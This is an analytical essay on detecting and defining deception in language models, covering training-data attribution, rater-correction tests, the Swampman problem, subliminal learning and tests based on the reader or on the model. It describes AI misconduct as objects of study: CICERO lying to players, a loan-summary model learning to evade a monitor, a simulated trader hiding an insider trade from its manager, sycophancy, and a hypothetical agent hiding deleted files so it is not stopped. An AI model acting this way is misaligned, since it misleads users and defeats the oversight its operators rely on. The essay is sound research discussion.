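Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tested. One reason was the approximation of H. Another was that fine-tuning may not have reached a minimum of the loss, as the formula assumes it has. The most fundamental reason was that changes in a model's weights don't always correspond to changes in its behaviour.

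**Pretraining.** Newer methods try to avoid some of these difficulties. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards and away from its own output, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most. They report better results than earlier methods on models with known training data.

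Investigators often don't know what data a model was trained on. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) ran a test on the version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights and had to assume that the model had trained on a certain public collection of web text. The test searched 99,642 passages, or about 51 million tokens, which is tiny compared with the amount of text such a model learns from.

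Even with the right data, finding influential documents may not give much control over a model's behavior. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on toxic language in a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The document scores did not separate toxic passages from common words and odd tokens in harmless text. Targeting individual tokens instead reduced toxicity to between a tenth and a quarter of its former level.

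**Preference data.** The most convincing success so far concerns OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same family. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) noticed that after DPO the model sometimes obeyed harmful requests if they came with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. To find the cause, they recorded the model's internal activity on the chosen and rejected answers for each of 378,341 preference pairs. They then looked for pairs where the difference in activity between the two answers pointed in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

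The researchers compared this method with one based on gradients and with a language model that rated how toxic the answers were. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training.

| How they chose the pairs to remove | Harmful replies after removing 3,000 pairs | After removing 30,000 pairs | Cost of ranking all the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 6.7% | – |
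| Internal activity | 5.1% | 2.9% | $30 |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 5.8% | $320 |
| Language model's ratings | 3.5% | 3.6% | $500 |

With no pairs removed, the rate was 7.6%. Many of the highest-ranked pairs were visibly faulty, with the chosen answer obeying a harmful request and the rejected one refusing. When Xiao and Aranguri swapped the two answers in 30,000 pairs instead of removing the pairs, the rate fell to 1.7%.

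The same method failed on OLMo 3's sycophancy, which didn't fall even when Blank and colleagues removed as many as 60,000 pairs. About 75,000 pairs chosen at random were enough to produce the full effect, so the cause seems to be spread across the whole dataset. A failed removal therefore doesn't rule out the data as the cause, because the remaining pairs may be enough to teach the habit. Swapping the teachers' answers throughout the dataset revealed a cause that removing pairs had not.

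Investigators can also apply attribution to the reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates which comparisons move a reward model closer to experts' judgments. An investigator could use this method to find raters whose choices moved it further from those judgments, though it wouldn't explain why they made those choices.

In reinforcement learning, the training data includes the model's own answers, so early answers affect the weights, which then affect later answers. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced attribution for this setting, but it considered only one round of training at a time, and its scores did not clearly correspond to what would have happened without a given example.

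In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace an example's influence through later rounds. They tested the method on two simulated walking robots by removing groups of examples and retraining. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects was 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, where 1 would be perfect. An older method that compares gradients without a curvature matrix, much like the identity case above, had correlations of 0.06 and 0.14. The new method is better, but a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to support a verdict.

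Nautiyal's experiment shows how an attribution method can appear to work when it doesn't. Nautiyal taught a small language model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to some early answers that contained "QZXBT", then used several attribution methods to look for those answers. The methods did four to five times better than chance, but in two of the three training runs, simply ranking the training steps by the size of their gradients did at least as well.

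Nautiyal used GRPO, which learns only from differences in reward, so the extra reward produced larger updates. The attribution methods found the steps where the model was learning, but among those steps they did little better than chance. Removing the rewarded answers and retraining worked much better. In a closely matched setup, this reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of other answers had no effect.

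### Judging the comparisons again

Even perfect attribution would not show why raters preferred an output, which is the fact that matters most for deception. Suppose it traces a model's habit of inventing sources to several hundred logged comparisons in which raters chose answers with invented sources. Those comparisons made the output more likely, but the raters may have chosen the answers because they believed the sources or because they liked the layout.

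An investigator can apply the correct-the-rater test to the log. The investigator asks new raters to judge the same pairs of answers under the original instructions, and tells half of them which sources are real.

In an invented example, four comparisons favoured an answer with an invented source.

| Comparison | Influence on the output | Choice of raters who know the source is invented |
|---|---|---|
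| 1 | 4 | Reversed |
| 2 | 3 | Unchanged |
| 3 | 2 | Reversed |
| 4 | 1 | Unchanged |

The two reversed comparisons have a combined influence of 6 out of 10, suggesting that false beliefs account for more than half of the effect, but only roughly, because Matlin and colleagues caution that individual scores don't add up to the effect of a group. The investigator should therefore put the informed raters' choices into the log, train a new reward model on it, repeat the preference training and see whether the model still invents sources as often.

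If attribution can't identify the important comparisons, as with OLMo 3's sycophancy, it is safer to sample the relevant ones at random. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this kind of test when they regraded public comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid, but they used a language model to do the grading and did not ask informed people to choose again.

### What outsiders can reconstruct

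Outsiders can do nearly everything described here with OLMo. They can find when a habit appeared in training, search the training data, remove part of it and retrain from a checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri called OLMo the only recent, competitive open model family for which the necessary materials are public. Yang and colleagues could also use Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, although Tülu 3 started from a Llama model whose pretraining text is not public.

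Even a fully open model may not suit the last step, because its preference data may contain no human choices to repeat. GPT-4o graded the answers in OLMo 2's preference data, and nearly all of OLMo 3's pairs came from a language model's judgment or from a fixed rule that preferred a larger teacher model's answer to a smaller one's. Public datasets such as Chatbot Arena do contain human choices, but usually between answers from two different models. An investigator who wanted human choices between one model's own answers, along with all of that model's checkpoints, might have to train a model for the purpose.

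For most commercial models, outsiders have only the developer's account. OpenAI said its sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback and memory and fresher data. It said each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. An outside commentary, *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, found this account informative about the decision to release the update but less informative about how the sycophancy arose.

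If there were only three changes, eight versions of the model would cover every combination, and testing all eight for sycophancy would show which changes mattered and whether they mattered only together. OpenAI says it tests such changes independently before combining them, so it probably already had some of these versions. Its account gives no results for them and includes neither the users' ratings nor the answers they rated. Without those, nobody outside the company can apply the correct-the-rater test.

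## When history is missing or disputed: tests that do not use it

Suppose two language models have identical weights. The first model got its weights from preference training, which favoured invented sources because raters believed them. The second got its weights from a faulty program that filled a file with random numbers, which happened to match the first model's. The two models respond to every prompt in the same way, so an invented source from either one is equally misleading. Yet under the working definition, only the first model deceives the user, because only its habit of inventing sources has a history of selection.

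This is awkward for any definition based on history. Such definitions are also hard to apply in practice, because a judge often has the model but not its training records.

### Swampman

The problem goes back to a thought experiment that the philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an atom-for-atom duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, called Swampman, walks and talks as Davidson would. But if mental states get their content from past selection, Swampman's thoughts are not about anything, because he has no past. Cappelen and Dever call this kind of result "arguably bad".

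Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, lists two related complaints about theories that use a state's history to determine what it represents. The first is that nobody can tell what a state represents if its history is unknown, and the second is that the history seems to have no effect of its own on what a creature does now. Both complaints also apply to deceptive functions. A model's weights and the prompt determine how likely each answer is, whatever the training was like. But nobody can try every prompt, so the history still helps predict what the model will do. If an investigator knows that invented sources fooled only the raters who couldn't check them during training, she knows to test how the model answers readers who can't check sources.

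Defenders of historical theories have several replies. According to the forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, David Papineau compares such a theory to the claim that water is H₂O. An imaginary man doesn't refute a theory of how actual minds work, just as an imaginary liquid that behaves exactly like water doesn't refute the claim about water. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), Shea thinks they could acquire it once Swampman starts learning from feedback. The accidental model would need further training to acquire content this way, because talking to users doesn't change its weights.

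The forum post also distinguishes two senses of "optimised". Something is historically optimised if a past process optimised it, and structurally optimised if it has the structure we would expect from optimisation, however it came about. Swampman and the accidental model are only structurally optimised. We could predict many of the model's answers by assuming that something had shaped them to convince readers.

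If structure is enough, though, some accidents also count. Gas particles somewhere in the universe may briefly spell out "1+1=2", and that patch of gas, taken alone, looks optimised to state a truth. The post describes this as a drawback one may choose to accept. The drawback is more serious for deception, because any wrong answer that happens to be convincing looks, taken alone, as if something had optimised it to convince. A judge would have to examine many answers to tell deception from an error that was convincing by chance.

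### Copied, distilled and merged models

Real models with identical weights are almost always copies, because models with unrelated histories are about as unlikely to match as Swampman is to exist. If a developer loads a model onto many servers, the copies meet Millikan's test for copying, so the model's learned behaviors keep their functions. They keep them even when a user downloads the weights and knows nothing about the training.

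Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, is less straightforward. A student that learns to invent sources from a teacher's invented sources has copied the habit. But a student can also acquire a trait that the teacher's outputs never mention, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". A student fine-tuned on the teacher's numbers sometimes named cats when asked for its favourite animal.

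*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that subliminal learning is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much this shared origin matters by comparing students of a biased teacher with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

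| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

LoRA, the method named in the first paper's title, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they updated all of a model's weights, so it can't be only an artefact of LoRA.

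These experiments concern harmless preferences, but a deceptive habit might pass between models in the same way. If the teacher had the habit because it misled raters, and the student has it only because the teacher did, the habit keeps its function when copied, even if the student's training text contained no falsehoods. The student would not inherit that function if the teacher gave misleading answers only because it was prompted to, as the first teacher was prompted to love cats. The teacher's behaviour would then have no history of selection to pass on. Investigators could train a second student on outputs from before the teacher's preference training and check whether the habit is missing.

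Developers also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of two versions fine-tuned from the same original. For example, one parent model might make up sources in 20% of its answers because this fooled raters, while the other does so in 1% and the merged model in 12%. If the habit disappears when researchers leave the first parent's changes out of the average, the merged model probably inherited it from the first parent.

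But merging models can also combine two harmless habits, such as citing figures and sounding confident, into a new habit of confidently citing false figures. The new habit has no deceptive function at first, just as it would have none if a single model had combined the two. It could acquire one if the developer made many merged models and kept those whose false figures convinced testers.

### Functions without history

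Some philosophers try to avoid the Swampman problem by defining functions without history. Timothy Schroeder says a thing has a function if a system with feedback regulates it towards doing something, as the body regulates its own temperature. Bence Nanay says a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. A newly formed Swampman could have functions under either theory.

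Hundertmark argues that these theories face a dilemma because both depend on what a system would do under certain conditions, and someone has to specify those conditions.

Functions come and go too easily if they depend on the system's actual conditions. On Schroeder's theory, a visual representation needs a system that would correct it if it were wrong. A blindfold prevents that correction, so a blindfolded person's visual images would have no content. On Nanay's theory, an animal in a shelter where nothing it does affects its fitness would lack the representations that guide action, even though it still acts.

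The other option is to use standard conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, because the standard conditions for dissolving don't include cling film. But for an eye or a brain, the standard conditions seem to be those in which everything works as designed. Hundertmark argues that design is a historical notion, and in living things it depends on selection, so this option also relies on history.

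A theory of deception that ignores history would face two difficulties. Suppose it said that a model's invented sources have the function of misleading people if they would mislead them. If "people" means the model's current users, the sources would lose that function whenever those users had a working search tool and regain it when the tool broke down. If it means a standard reader, the theory would have to explain why that reader can't search. The obvious explanation is that the raters in training couldn't, which is a fact about the model's history.

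Hundertmark thinks the most promising solution is to base functions on what things of a type do, rather than on one individual's dispositions, but this requires sorting things into types without relying on history. Someone who only wants to protect users can accept the first option, because a warning about a model should change when its readers gain or lose the means to check it. That person needs to measure the model's present effects, which doesn't require a theory of function.

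### Tests based on the reader

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, counts a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move the reader's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. In those conditions, she has seen all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that a supplement works, but would say 60% under semi-ideal conditions. An answer that lowers her estimate to 20% is deceptive, even if it contains nothing false. So is one that raises it to 90%, because she ends up 30 points from the estimate she would endorse, when she started only 20 points away.

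To avoid paternalism, Tarsney compares the reader's beliefs with what she would believe if she were better informed, rather than with the truth. If the standard were the truth, an AI system that hid evidence about a vaccine's side effects might not count as deceptive, as long as the reader ended up with the right view of the vaccine's safety. Oddly, though, a true answer can count as deceptive under Tarsney's test if all the public evidence on the question is misleading. Tarsney also expects the test to take thousands of hours of work for a single model, because evaluators would have to measure people's beliefs before and after they read the model's outputs, and again after they had studied the question.

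An audit method called *ASSERT* (2026) adds a condition about importance by treating deception in conversation as a material misrepresentation, such as claiming to have verified something the model never checked. A misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly change the user's understanding, reliance or decision in a way that matters to the task. A wrong dose of medicine would meet this condition, but a wrong date of birth in small talk usually would not.

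Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) look for a pattern in the model's behaviour as well as an effect on readers. Their survey, also called *AI Deception*, counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. One example is CICERO, Meta's system for playing the strategy game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO arranged with Germany to trick England, then promised to defend England. In another game, it explained a ten-minute outage by claiming to have been on the phone with its girlfriend.

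Park and colleagues' definition is broad enough to cover flattery and the repetition of popular misconceptions. Shkolnikov considers it useful for classifying risks but too coarse to explain why a model misleads people. The definition also doesn't entirely avoid history, because Park and colleagues often refer to how the system was trained when they identify which outcome the false beliefs promote.

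### Tests based on the model

Other tests depend on what is going on in the model. Ward and colleagues (2023) keep the traditional definition of deception, based on the deceiver's intentions and beliefs. According to Tarsney, they state it mathematically using structural causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' choices and other events affect one another. A judge can use such a diagram to check whether an agent would have chosen differently if its words could not have changed anyone's belief. But to apply the definition to a language model, the judge must first work out what the model believes and is trying to do.

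Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale that researchers developed for animals.

- Passive deception doesn't depend on what the deceiver does at the time. Stick insects deceive in this way.
- Conditioned deception is a response to a cue. For example, a dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining has led to playtime in the garden. Similarly, a model may give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, because researchers trained it to.
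- Complex deception happens *because of* its effect on someone's mind, as when a poker player bluffs.

Researchers can tell conditioned deception from complex deception by changing what the audience believes. If a dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned a routine.

Whether a habit has the function of deceiving doesn't depend on how complex the habit is. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. This could be complex deception or just a reflex. In either case, the habit is functionally deceptive if the monitor can be in a false state and the summaries were rewarded because they put it in one.

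Shkolnikov's taxonomy divides the question of mechanism into four smaller ones:

1. Did the model make a choice before it reported one?
2. Did it favour the false output, or did the random selection of tokens produce it?
3. Did the advantage of misleading someone contribute to that preference?
4. Where did the strategy come from?

Shkolnikov tested two openly available models, from the Gemma and Qwen families. The models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". They later named options across the whole range, and had made no choice that they could report. When the prompt gave them a secret choice, they assigned about 99.9% probability to it. A model that contradicts itself in a guessing game may therefore have made no choice to lie about.

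For the third question, a simulated trader had used inside information, and the prompt varied whether its manager already knew. When the manager did not know, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen. The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. In Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was in positive form and 8 points when it was in negative form.

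The fourth question still depends on the models' training history. Giving the models a deceptive tactic made them much more likely to conceal the trade than giving them only a motive. But when the prompt supplied no tactic, Shkolnikov could not rule out that a model had learned one in pretraining.

### Four outputs compared

Consider four invented outputs, each of which its reader believes:

- an answer that cites an invented trial, from a model whose raters favoured such answers because they believed them
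- a wrong guess at a stranger's birthday
- a swindlers' letter that spread by fooling people, which a pretrained model reproduces as a real offer
- a planned lie, in which an AI agent that has deleted a client's files reports that all is well so that its manager won't stop the task

Suppose that only the planned lie would have been different if the reader had already known the truth, and that training never favoured such lies.

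| Test | Invented trial | Wrong guess | Copied scam | Planned lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working definition | Deceptive | Error | Deceptive | Not functionally deceptive |
| Tarsney | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Park and colleagues | Deceptive | Error | Deceptive, if the model does this regularly | Deceptive, if it is part of a pattern |
| Ward and colleagues | Not deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive, though whoever sends it may be deceiving | Deceptive |
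| Smith and colleagues | Conditioned | Error | Conditioned | Complex |
| Shkolnikov | No sign that misleading the reader was the reason | Error, or an accident of sampling | Strategy came from the training text | Misleading the reader was part of the reason; source of the strategy unknown |

A planned lie is the clearest case of deception in the ordinary sense, but the working definition excludes it because a plan made for one occasion has no history of selection. An output that is not functionally deceptive may therefore still be dishonest, so a judge should report any evidence of intent to deceive separately.

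Such evidence is hard to get. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming by AI systems with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were impressed by anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it. A single transcript in which a model seems to plan a lie could be similarly misleading if the prompt suggested the plan. Researchers need control conditions, such as one in which the manager already knows about the deleted files.

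### Choosing a test for a purpose

The tests based on the reader are best for protecting users, because readers need a warning about a harmful guess as much as about a harmful lie. These tests also give the same result for the two models with identical weights, as they should.

Judging blame is different because a language model's intentions presumably matter, if it can be blameworthy at all. Ward and colleagues' question about intentions is therefore the relevant one. Tarsney leaves mental states out of the definition of deception but accepts that they might affect whether a system deserves blame.

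Knowing the level of deception helps predict what a model will do next. A conditioned habit should continue even when the reader is plainly sceptical, so ordinary testing can usually find it. But a model capable of complex deception might behave well whenever it detects a test. Smith and colleagues want deception detectors mainly for this reason.

Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure sycophancy and reduce it by changing the later stages of training, without deciding whether it is deception. But knowing the history helps them choose what to change. The same extra training would have the same effect on the two models with identical weights, but only the developer of the first also has to fix the raters' judgments. Otherwise, the next model trained on those judgments is likely to invent sources too.
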